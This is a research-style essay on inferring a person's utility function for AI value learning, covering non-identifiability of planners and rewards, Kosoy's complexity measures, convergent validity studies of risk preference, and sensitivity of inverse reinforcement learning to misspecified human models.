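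I think the critic is right about the gap, and Armstrong and Mindermann present this half of their argument as a conjecture. Armstrong answered that a sensible account also specifies how biased she is in each situation. If the intended pair were as short as her policy, there would have to be a simple way to read her biases off her policy, and people have long looked for one without success. Their failure is some evidence that there isn't one, but the search has mostly been done by people who couldn't see her full policy. Another participant made the stronger point that physics probably works by simple laws that act on any starting state, but it would be astonishing if a single reward function in someone's head drove everything she did.

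Even if the critic is right about the simplest pair, the reversed pair is still a problem. If writing its two minus signs takes 5 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the intended pair by 32 to 1. But by the argument about the angels, the odds will always stay at 32 to 1, which leaves about a 3% chance that the right reward function is the opposite of the one we chose. And in a programming language whose planners minimise by default, the intended pair might be the one that needs the minus signs.

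The analogy with physics also fails where it matters most, because no experiment can show that one of two behaviourally identical reward functions is wrong. A physicist who only wants predictions can use a degenerate pair, because its predictions are the same. The critic made the fair point that we also use laws to work out what would have happened if things had been different, and a law that merely lists what did happen is useless for that. But a scientist can often answer such questions by running another experiment.

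### Kosoy's penalty and the contrived utility function

Kosoy also thinks that behaviour can reveal a utility function. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses the problem using the greedy pair, whose reward function is the contrived utility function described earlier. The pair fits any behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule it out, and Kosoy uses the penalty on complexity to do so.

Under the 2022 form, the contrived function does worse than "smoke more" on the ten evenings but better on a long enough record. If the program that generates the smoker's choices is 1,000 bits long, and she keeps smoking on eight evenings in ten, the contrived function does better after about 1,400 evenings, or nearly four years. A program for a whole human brain would be far longer, but a person also makes far more than one choice an evening.

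The calculation assumes that a program of fixed length produces her choices. If her occasional refusals were truly random, anyone copying her exactly would have to list them, which would take about 0.72 bits an evening, and the two functions would keep roughly equal scores. So the objection is strongest when her behaviour has a compact explanation, which is also when we would most like the measure to work.

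The 2023 form avoids this because it scores a utility function by the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as hers. Her own policy always qualifies, so before the penalty no utility function can score higher than the complexity of her policy. The contrived function reaches that maximum, but the penalty cancels all of it, however long the record is.

The indifferent pair also scores badly, because when nothing has value, the simplest policy does as well as any other. The anti-greedy pair scores even worse, because every policy does at least as well as hers. Kosoy's measure therefore penalizes all three degenerate pairs, which a plain preference for simplicity can't do.

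The measure does this by building in a planner. It credits a person with goals that she achieves unusually well, which is a normative assumption, though a mild and often reasonable one. For someone who mostly gets what she wants, it also rules out the reversed account. But it favors the wrong account of the smoker, at least if it considers only her evenings. Counting her attempts to quit as part of her policy might save the hyperbolic account, but only if she tries to quit competently, and it seems strange for the answer to depend on that.

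### What a failed prediction can rule out

Prediction can still reject a definition if it includes a planner. A planner and a reward function together imply a policy, and if the person does something else, that combination is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example about manipulation, which might be an advert that makes someone buy things she has no use for. They consider two planners and two reward functions. One planner is always rational, and the other is rational until someone manipulates the person, after which she does what the manipulator wants. One reward function always contains her ordinary preferences, and the other switches to the manipulator's preferences after the manipulation.

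One of the four combinations, in which she is always rational and her preferences never change, predicts that the advert will have no effect, so her first pointless purchase refutes it. The other three all predict the purchase, but they differ on whether the advert changed what she wants or led her to act against it. A designer would need to know which of these happened before letting an AI system advertise to her.

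A failed prediction also doesn't show that the reward function is wrong, because by the theorem some other planner would make the same reward function fit the person's choices. Under noisy rationality, the smoker's choices count against a preference for refusing only because the model rules out negative β.

A definition that leaves more open is also harder to contradict. If the planner is perfectly rational and any reward function is allowed, no behaviour can contradict the definition, because a contrived reward function will always fit. Zilberstein and colleagues could score below 100% on the ten held-back answers only because they required the utility function to be linear in six results. The restriction also had a practical purpose, which was to make the function learnable from 40 questions. They proved that if utility functions could take any form in which a better result never lowers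 utility, finding the best outcome for just two people could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results.

For prediction to be an informative test, the tester should fix the planner and the permitted utility functions before looking at the held-back choices, include questions on which people differ, and repeat some questions to find the ceiling on accuracy. A score far below the ceiling is good evidence against the definition as a whole. A score near the ceiling is weaker evidence for the definition, because a definition with the wrong planner can also predict well, and the score can't distinguish a definition from its reversal.

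## Agreement between independent methods of inference

Another way to test a utility definition is to apply a different definition to the same person and see whether the results agree. Psychologists call the degree of agreement between different measures of the same thing convergent validity. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two definitions are unlikely to make the same mistake. Similarly, when two witnesses describe the same car, the second description adds much more evidence if they have never met than if they talked beforehand.

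Suppose a method returns either "she wants to quit" or "she wants to smoke" for our smoker, and is right 80% of the time. It is then four times as likely to return "quit" if she wants to quit (80%) as if she wants to smoke (20%). If we start from even odds, one "quit" result raises the odds that she wants to quit to 4 to 1. Now suppose a second method, just as accurate, also returns "quit". If the two methods' errors are independent, the chance that both return "quit" is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if she wants to quit and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if she wants to smoke, so the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the methods always make the same errors, the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

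Most pairs of methods are partly independent. If the second method repeats the first one's answer half the time and works independently otherwise, agreement gives odds of 6 to 1 that the shared answer is right. Even a one-in-ten chance of repetition cuts the odds from 16 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

Agreement among more methods can be weaker evidence if the methods may share a flaw. Suppose each method is right 80% of the time, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a common flaw makes them all give the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time. If four methods agree, the odds that their answer is right are about 21 to 1, compared with 256 to 1 if they were known to be independent. If ten agree, the odds are only about 9 to 1. Ten independent methods would all be right only 11% of the time, so when ten methods agree, a common flaw becomes a likely explanation.

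### Where shared errors come from

Two definitions of a person's utility function share an error if both assume noisy rationality and the person's mistakes are not random. Suppose one definition fits a reward function to the smoker's ten evenings with her friend, and another to her purchases from the cigarette machine in the bar. Both treat what she does more often as what she wants more, so both will return "smoke more", whether she loves cigarettes or discounts hyperbolically and regrets every one. Their agreement is decent evidence that the ten evenings were typical of her behavior, but it isn't evidence about whether her habit is a mistake.

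Methods can also share an error because they use the same data. In the heart-transplant study, for instance, the language models and the linear function used the same earlier answers. If a participant had misunderstood one of the six outcomes, the misunderstanding would have affected both.

Two methods of inference can agree because they share a bias, and this can happen in experiments on risk-taking. According to the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences (2022)*, most tasks that measure how much risk people like to take tend to misclassify random choice as a taste for risk. If most people take the safer gamble in seven choices out of ten, someone who tosses a coin each time takes it in about five and so appears to like risk unusually much. She will appear to like risk on a second task too if it has the same bias, and a researcher could easily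 mistake the agreement between the two tasks for evidence that she does.

### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to detect such errors. They started from the observation that any test score depends partly on the trait and partly on the way of measuring it. Two questionnaires about kindness may agree because both measure kindness, or because some people tick "agree" next to everything. To separate these explanations, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulating every correlation between the resulting scores. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, at least along a straight line, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.)

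They had four requirements for the table:

- Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well above zero.
- They should correlate more highly than scores for different traits from different methods.
- They should also correlate more highly than scores for different traits from the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

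Agreement alone satisfies only the first requirement. The rest concern discriminant validity, the degree to which measures of different things differ.

One of the studies they reanalysed is close to our subject because it measured simple wants. In 1937 E. E. Anderson tested hunger and thirst in rats with an obstruction box, where the animal has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants, and an activity wheel, where it runs. The table shows the correlations between the measures. The diagonal gives each measure's correlation with itself, where Anderson reported one.

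| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | 0.58 | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | not reported | | |
| Hunger, wheel | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.83 | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Hunger and thirst measured on the wheel correlate at 0.87, about as highly as each wheel measure correlates with itself, so the wheel seems to measure mainly how much a rat runs, whether it is hungry or thirsty. Without that comparison, the correlation of 0.48 between hunger on the wheel and hunger in the box might look satisfactory. The two measures of thirst correlate at only 0.33, less than the 0.35 between thirst on the wheel and hunger in the box. Campbell and Fiske found that few published tests met all their requirements, and that the method often had larger effects than the trait.

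The same design would work for utility definitions. Defining what a person wants implies that her wants differ from her habits, beliefs and abilities. Suppose two definitions both give smoking a high utility for our smoker. We could also apply them to something she does every day without caring about it, such as taking the same seat on the bus. If both give the seat a high utility too, they are probably measuring habit, and their agreement about smoking is little evidence that she wants to smoke. This check is not decisive because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, a study can show that a measure differs from the traits it includes, but never that it differs from all others.

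They also note that the line between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with everything is a nuisance to someone measuring kindness but the object of study for someone measuring agreeableness. Similarly, a designer who wants to capture the smoker's considered wishes will treat her craving as contamination, while one who wants to explain her behavior in the evenings will try to measure it, and correlations can't be used to determine which designer is right.

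### Risk preference

Researchers have compared methods most thoroughly for risk preference, a person's willingness to take risks. It is a single feature of a utility function. Economists often write the utility of an amount of money x as

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where r measures risk aversion. Someone with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and someone with a higher r gives up more of the average to avoid risk.

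Two popular tasks illustrate how a researcher infers r. In the "bomb" task, a participant collects boxes from a grid of 100. Each box is worth €0.50, but one hides a bomb that wipes out her earnings if she has collected it. Collecting k boxes pays 0.5k with probability (100 − k)/100, so a person with risk aversion r (below 1) does best with

k = 100(1 − r) / (2 − r).

If she stops at 33 boxes, her r is about 0.5. In another task, she picks one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain €9 to an even chance of €0 or €24. With r = 0.5, her best choice is the gamble that pays €4.50 or €18. If she takes the certain €9 instead, her r must be about 3 or more.

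The difference matters to anyone who acts on her behalf. With r = 0.5, an even chance of €10,000 or €40,000 is worth as much to her as a certain €22,500. With r = 3, it is worth only as much as a certain €13,700 or so. An AI system managing her savings would therefore refuse to sell the gamble for €18,000 if it used r = 0.5, but would agree if it used r = 3.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitude, such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" Nine came from behavioural tasks, most with real money at stake, and eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic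 review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data from long-running surveys, and their analysis of agreement covered 356 measures and 460,333 respondents. Both groups reported average correlations between pairs of measures.

| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-reports of attitude | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.18 | 0.21 |
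| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-report and frequency | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Self-report and behavioural task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Frequency and behavioural task | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

These numbers are low. A correlation of 0.06 means one measure accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. Frey and colleagues also ranked all the participants from boldest to most cautious on each task, and the average ranks were almost what they would be if the rankings were unrelated. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures.

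Self-reports were also more stable over time than behavioural tasks. When 109 participants in Basel and Berlin repeated the whole battery after six months, the average correlation between their first and second results was 0.68 for self-reports, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, R, which captures what the measures have in common. R explained much of the variation in self-reports and frequency measures but little or none in the behavioural tasks, and its correlation over the six months was 0.85. Under a stricter rule for including measures, none of the behavioural tasks stayed in the model.

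This result was awkward for economists, many of whom regard choices with money at stake as better evidence than what people say. But the self-reports could still be wrong, since they may agree only because they share a method. The frequency measures are self-reports too. A man who thinks of himself as a daredevil may describe himself that way on every form and remember taking risks more often than he did. In response to this objection, Frey and colleagues cited research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports by people who knew the participants, while behavioural tasks correlated with those reports at only about 0.1. Reports by acquaintances are a more independent method, though acquaintances may base them on what the person has told them.

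### Bad instruments or no single trait

Campbell and Fiske wrote that when two methods fail to agree, neither may measure the trait, only one may measure it, or there may be no single trait to measure. Mata, Frey and colleagues describe similar possibilities for risk preference, which could be one trait that shows up across all areas of life or several separate traits for money, health, recreation and so on.

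Some of the disagreement does come from noisy instruments. If two measures each contain a lot of random error, their scores can't correlate highly even when they measure exactly the same thing. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two measures' reliabilities, that is, of their correlations with themselves. With the averages from Basel and Berlin, the correlation between self-reports and behavioural tasks rises from 0.06 to

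0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11.

Frey and colleagues applied the correction to each pair of measures separately. The correlations rose, some of them greatly, but the gap between behavioural tasks and the other measures remained.

Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2%, and whether they were of the same type accounted for 7.5%. The figure for reliability may understate the effect of noise on the behavioural tasks, whose average reliability in their data was only 0.25. Two tasks that noisy could not be expected to correlate much above 0.25, so the observed correlation of 0.20 is close to the maximum. Self-reports and frequency measures are clearer evidence that noise alone does not explain the weak agreement. Both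 have reliabilities of about 0.6, yet they correlate with each other at about 0.1 or less, and correcting for unreliability raises this to no more than about 0.17.

A measure can also be fairly consistent without measuring what it is meant to. In one common task, people earn more with each pump of a simulated balloon, but the balloon may burst. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* combined 220 studies with 51,932 participants. People's scores correlated at 0.54 with their own later scores, but agreed little or not at all with other measures of risk-taking. The task seems to measure something else, perhaps how people learn from bursts, so a utility definition built on it would be stable but probably wrong.

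Even results from similar tasks support the possibility that there is no single trait. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four standard tasks, including the two described above, and converted each person's choices into a range of values for r. The ranges were compatible in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks. Simulated students, whose choices were drawn at random from those of the whole group, varied about as much. Holzmeister and Stefan note that Andreas Pedroni and colleagues reported much the same in 2017 for six tasks. In that study, the variation remained after allowing for measurement error and for people's skill with numbers. People also did not consistently follow either expected utility theory or prospect theory, a rival account in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities.

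Holzmeister and Stefan then asked the students how risky they thought their choices had been. Their answers varied with the estimates of r from task to task, so a student who took more risk with the boxes than with the coin flips tended to know it. This suggests that the students wanted to take more risk in some settings than in others, and perhaps enjoyed the boxes. It is harder to explain if they had one level of risk aversion and made mistakes in applying it.

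Different results from two tasks don't prove that a person's risk preferences are inconsistent. We can check whether her preference is the same in both tasks only if we assume that both measure it properly, and we can check whether they measure it properly only if we assume that her preference is the same in both. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that nobody can test either assumption on its own, and that calling her inconsistent requires both. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises a similar problem, because the same choices fit either a stable want and a changing way of acting on it, or a changing want and a stable way of acting on it.

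Some patterns of choice do go together. *Is it All Connected?* measured eleven well-known patterns in 190 laboratory subjects. People who weighed losses more heavily than gains also tended to ask more for something they owned than they would pay for it, as prospect theory predicts, and people who distorted probabilities tended to be more averse to risk. Results like these come close to meeting Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement, because a theory predicted in advance which measures should go together. They are also more useful to a designer than a single high correlation, because a flaw shared by the measures is unlikely to reproduce the whole predicted pattern.

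These results are fairly discouraging for utility definitions. Risk preference is among the simplest features of a utility function, often a single number, and researchers have studied it for more than fifty years. Yet sensible methods still give different values for the same person. If definitions disagree this much about risk preference, they are unlikely to agree about how much she values friendship or privacy. Kosoy's comparison with the sun, whose centre stays in the same place wherever one draws the edge, requires more convergence than anyone has found here. Averaging the methods would produce a number, but if people want different amounts of risk in different settings, that number would be wrong in most of them.

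### Computability

Logicians in the 1930s had the kind of success that a designer of utility definitions would like to have. They wanted an exact definition of "effectively computable", an informal term for functions that a person can calculate by following fixed rules, as in long multiplication. Alonzo Church proposed the functions definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Jacques Herbrand and Kurt Gödel had defined the recursive functions using systems of equations. Church and his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser proved that these two definitions, which looked quite different, pick out exactly the same functions.

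In November 1935, Church wrote to Kleene that Gödel had called the proposal based on the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, these doubts are a likely reason why Church stated his thesis in terms of recursive functions. Proving the definitions equivalent didn't remove the doubts, because two equivalent definitions can both be too narrow, leaving out some function that a person could calculate by a rule nobody had thought of. The logicians had also checked many functions, and every one that seemed computable fitted the definition, but this didn't rule out an exception either.

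Alan Turing's 1936 paper changed Gödel's mind. Turing began with a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, has only a limited number of distinguishable states of mind, and changes only a little of what is on the page at each step. A simple machine can imitate each of these steps, so it can calculate whatever the person can. This argument connects the definition to its target, whereas the equivalence proofs only connect one definition to another. Gödel wrote to Georg Kreisel in 1965 that he had been "completely convinced only by Turing's paper". Turing also proved his definition equivalent to Church's, so the agreement between the two definitions became valuable once one of them had its own justification. But that justification rested on disputable premises, and Gödel himself later questioned whether the number of states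 of mind is limited.

A comparable result for utility definitions would be a proof that two differently constructed definitions return the same utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit, for every person or at least for a broad class of people. Noisy rationality and Christiano's long deliberation are unlikely to be equivalent, since they treat the smoker so differently. They differ because they are meant to capture different senses of "what she wants", not because either measures badly. Equivalence is a reasonable hope only among definitions meant to capture the same sense.

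The result would also need an analysis like Turing's, which starts from what wanting involves and derives the function from it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the nearest thing we have, but it applies only to people whose choices meet its consistency conditions, and the choices of the students in Innsbruck and the smoker don't meet them. Extending the analysis to them means deciding which of their departures from the conditions are errors and which are part of what they want. Turing could rely on nearly everyone recognising a calculation, whereas people disagree about which part of the smoker's evenings is the error.

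## Stability when the modelling choices change

Every utility definition contains choices that its designer could have made differently. Someone who uses noisy rationality has to pick a discount rate, a prior over reward functions and a way of describing outcomes, and someone who uses Kosoy's measure has to pick a programming language in which to count bits. To test stability, the designer changes these choices one at a time and checks whether the inferred utility function still ranks outcomes in the same order. The test is easy to run because it requires only one definition and one set of data. If swapping one reasonable choice for another changes the order, part of the result came from the designer rather than the person.

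Even the way outcomes are described can have this effect. Suppose a man is indifferent between a flat of 50 square metres with a 20-minute commute and one of 70 square metres with a 40-minute commute. One analyst assumes that utility rises in proportion to floor space, and concludes that a square metre makes up for a minute of travel. Another assumes that equal percentage increases in space are worth the same. Both assumptions fit his indifference exactly. But if he is offered a flat of 102 square metres with a 70-minute commute, the first analyst ranks it above the 70-square-metre flat, because it adds 32 square metres for 30 more minutes of travel. The second ranks it below, because on that scale the extra space makes up for only about 22 minutes.

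### Kosoy's expectation of stability

Kosoy expects a good definition to pass this test, by analogy with Solomonoff induction. This method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The length depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. But two ordinary languages can disagree about a program's complexity by no more than the fixed length of a translator between them. Kosoy expects that all "non-contrived" choices in extracting a person's utility function will likewise lead to similar functions, close enough that a superintelligent system maximising any of them would bring about an excellent world.

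The analogy is weak when two accounts of a person predict exactly the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs do. If the translators take 10 bits, two languages can disagree about the odds between two theories by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million. That hardly matters when the theories make different predictions, because twenty observations that each favour the true theory by 2 to 1 make up for it, but no amount of data reduces the disagreement when the predictions are identical.

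Kosoy's own measure does more than prefer short descriptions, so it has a better chance of staying stable when the description language changes. It scores a candidate utility function by the difference between two complexities. Changing the language shifts each complexity by at most the length c of a translator, so it shifts a score by at most 2c and the gap between two candidates by at most 4c. With 100-bit translators, a candidate that leads by more than 400 bits in one language also leads in the other. In the smoker example, "smoke more" and "smoke less" score about the same after ten evenings, so neither has such a lead.

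This bound covers only the language used to measure complexity. The definition also needs a language to fix the prior over environments, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that changing this second language can change the measure by more than a bounded amount. A different prior amounts to different beliefs about the world, and different combinations of beliefs and wants can explain the same behaviour. If the smoker acts as though a cigarette carries an expected harm of 3, she may foresee a harm of 30 with a probability of 10%, or a harm of 6 with a probability of 50%. A designer who attributes the wrong one of these beliefs to her will get the size of the harm wrong by a factor of five.

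Kosoy also has a broader measure that searches over priors and utility functions together, and this one does change by only a bounded amount. But the search may return either description of the smoker. Kosoy does not expect stability for every policy, since there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, but hopes stability will appear as a policy becomes more agent-like.

The 2023 uniqueness conjecture concerns the extreme case of a policy that is perfectly optimal under a known prior. Under the conjecture, any two computable utility functions for which the policy is optimal are locally equivalent, meaning that each possible history has a beginning long enough that the two functions differ only in zero point and unit on the histories that share it. Kosoy asked only for local agreement because a small reward that comes up a few times may never affect the best policy.

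Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture might be true, but the original is false as stated, because utilities after an action the agent never takes don't affect its policy. This weakens the case for stability, because a powerful AI system could put a person in situations she would never have entered by herself, where the inferred utility function may be arbitrary.

### Which planner errors are harmless

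In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) considered an observer who assumes one planner while the person follows another. They called two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Their result applies when the assumed planner never produces the same policy from two inequivalent reward functions. They proved that the observer's error is then harmless if and only if, whatever the person's reward function is, she behaves as the assumed planner would with an equivalent one.

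An error in β, the reliability parameter of noisy rationality, meets this condition. If the person's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers rewards that are all twice as large as they should be, but their ranking stays the same. The error would matter only if someone compared the strength of this person's wishes with another person's.

Other small errors can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if an observer infers a person's reward function from their actions using the wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of what those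 actions lead to, the result is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true function, however small the error.

The proof uses added rewards that cancel out at the discount factor the observer assumes but not at the real one. Suppose that an evening at the bar is worth 1.4 to the smoker, and that she discounts each day by a factor of 0.91. Now add a bonus of 900 for going to the bar and a penalty of 1,000 the next day. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 discounts the penalty to 900, which cancels the bonus, so the reward functions with and without these additions predict the same behaviour. At her real factor the penalty is discounted to 910, and the evening is worth 901.4 − 910 = −8.6. The observer can therefore fit her behaviour perfectly with a reward function that, at her real factor, makes the bar something to avoid. If the observer's factor were wrong by only 0.0001, a bonus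 of 90,000 and a penalty of 100,000 would have the same effect.

Nobody has wishes like this, and an observer with a sensible prior would choose the function without the additions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analysed the worst case, and suggest that restricting the permitted reward functions might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true function is still permitted. But people do have large opposing interests many years apart, and in such cases an ordinary error is enough to cause the problem.

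Suppose a year of smoking gives the woman some pleasure now and a harm of 100 in twenty years. The observer knows the size of the harm and sees that she is indifferent between smoking and not smoking, so the pleasure must equal the discounted harm. If she discounts by a factor of 0.97 a year, the pleasure is 100 × 0.97^20 ≈ 54.4. An observer who assumes 0.96 gets 100 × 0.96^20 ≈ 44.2.

Then a new treatment removes the harm, and an AI system has to choose between a year's cigarettes for her and a holiday that she values at 50. She would rather have the cigarettes, but the inferred function ranks the holiday first. An error of one percentage point in the discount factor has reversed the preference, although both factors fit her past choices equally well. If the harm were forty years away, the higher estimate of the pleasure would be about 50% above the lower one. Published estimates of how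 quickly people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, so an observer is unlikely to estimate her discount factor to within a point.

Errors in the record of behaviour can also mislead. Under noisy rationality, a woman who accepts 50.1% of the cigarettes she is offered and one who accepts 49.9% have opposite preferences, and an observer would need hundreds of thousands of evenings to tell them apart. The observer can't recover β (how reliably a person acts on her preferences) from behaviour, so near-random choices could come from someone who cares little or from someone who cares a great deal and is very bad at acting on it.

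### How typical the bad cases are

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, although they also began with a bad case. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer uses her choice to infer a parameter θ. When θ is high, high numbers give the most reward. She chooses as the noisy rationality model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model implies to pick from a tiny interval around one particular high number. If she picks exactly that number, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer a θ near 1, while one who uses the correct model will infer a θ below 0.001. The interval can be so narrow that the two models almost always make the same predictions.

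This construction places the bias exactly where the data happened to fall, and Hong and colleagues argue that real biases are unlikely to do so. They proved a reassuring result for planners that are regular in a certain sense. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never turn someone who already prefers chocolate towards vanilla. For such planners,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D,

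where D measures how far the assumed behaviour diverges from the real behaviour, and c how strongly the regularity condition holds. A better model of the person then gives a tighter limit on the error.

The limit can still be very loose. For an observer with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ the assumed and real factors. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and factors of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives about 0.16. With 0.96 and 0.97 it gives about 33, which allows the two planners to behave in entirely different ways. The real divergence may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak for people who care about the distant future.

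In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate their play, then had an observer infer the pad's position under a series of assumed planners, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the assumed planner came closer to the real players, with no sudden failures.

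The evidence is encouraging, but the only unknown part of the reward in this experiment was a single number. An observer could be wrong about where the landing pad was but could never conclude that the players wanted to crash. A utility definition for a whole person has to leave many more possibilities open. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. They object to the measure of error too, because a very small reward function and its negative are numerically close but recommend opposite policies.

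### Mistakes about what the person sees, knows and believes

Some errors in modelling how a person plans are large from the start. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a short-sighted person on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. If she looks no more than four steps ahead, she sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Across their simulations, using the wrong model of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

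An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), describe a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared both will wrongly infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot is so wrong about her options that her choice looks like the worst possible one for her true reward, and its estimate of her reward moves strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid errors may be able to choose the safer kind.

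Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied a person who doesn't yet know her own preferences, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that she likes thrillers best. They first assumed only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. An observer who always predicts that her latest choice is her favourite then does almost as well as she does. If her total loss over 1,000 films is 30, the observer's is at most 31.

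Under this assumption, an observer cannot recover the rest of her reward function, because once she has settled on thrillers, her choices no longer show how much more she likes comedies than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assumed that she is noisily rational and that her estimates approach her true rewards. With this assumption, an observer can recover the whole function, up to a constant, by counting how often she picks each kind of film. The observer identifies the same favourite under both assumptions, but what they can infer about her other preferences depends on which one they make. An AI system that offers her new combinations of options needs to know those other preferences.

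People's beliefs about an AI system also affect which behaviour they prefer from it. Many developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the car will prefer the short road, and someone who doesn't will prefer the long one, even if both want the same thing.

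In a simplified version of their example, a small difference in beliefs reverses a preference. Suppose a short, risky road leads to either a win worth 1 or a loss of 1, and a safe road is worth 0. A person who puts the chance of a loss at 45% prefers the risky road, and one who puts it at 55% prefers the safe road. A designer who assumes that both expect perfect driving will wrongly conclude that the second dislikes short journeys. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues used simple priming to change participants' beliefs about a system's abilities, and the participants' stated preferences changed significantly.

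### Better prediction with worse inference

Predictive accuracy is not a reliable way to choose between planners, because a planner can predict a person's choices better and still infer her preferences less accurately. Suppose the smoker discounts hyperbolically. An observer who treats her choice each evening as a coin toss will predict it badly but will draw no conclusion about whether she wants to smoke. Assuming noisy rationality would improve the predictions a lot, but the observer would then wrongly conclude that she wants to smoke.

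Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the planner and the preferences of language models together. They instructed the models to hold particular priorities, such as their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality or the environment, and had them play three games about shared resources. A small contribution to the common fund could mean that a model gives little weight to others, plans only one step ahead or discounts future benefits. In the fitting, a change in the estimate of one of these factors can offset a change in another.

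Estimating both parts together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning, and estimates from one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, but their weights varied from game to game. The language models may not have followed their instructions equally well in each game, so the variation does not necessarily mean the estimates were wrong. Even so, a designer who looked only at predictions would have seen an improvement and could have missed the variation in the weights.

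### Whether there is a precise preference to find

Instability can come from failing to measure a preference that exists, but it could also mean that the person has no preference as precise as a utility function requires. Economists have debated this in connection with preference purification, the dominant approach to measuring the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent. Economists who use it assign such a person a consistent set of preferences and treat any choice that departs from them as a mistake, which a policy might correct.

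Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this assumes an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences are distorted by a psychological shell. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that this picture is implausible and considers a better defence of purification, which is that the purified preferences are the ones the person ought to have, given her own desires, because rationality requires consistency. Thoma accepts that requirement but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. Rationality may require someone to make her preferences precise, but rationality and her desires together may not determine which precise preferences she should adopt.

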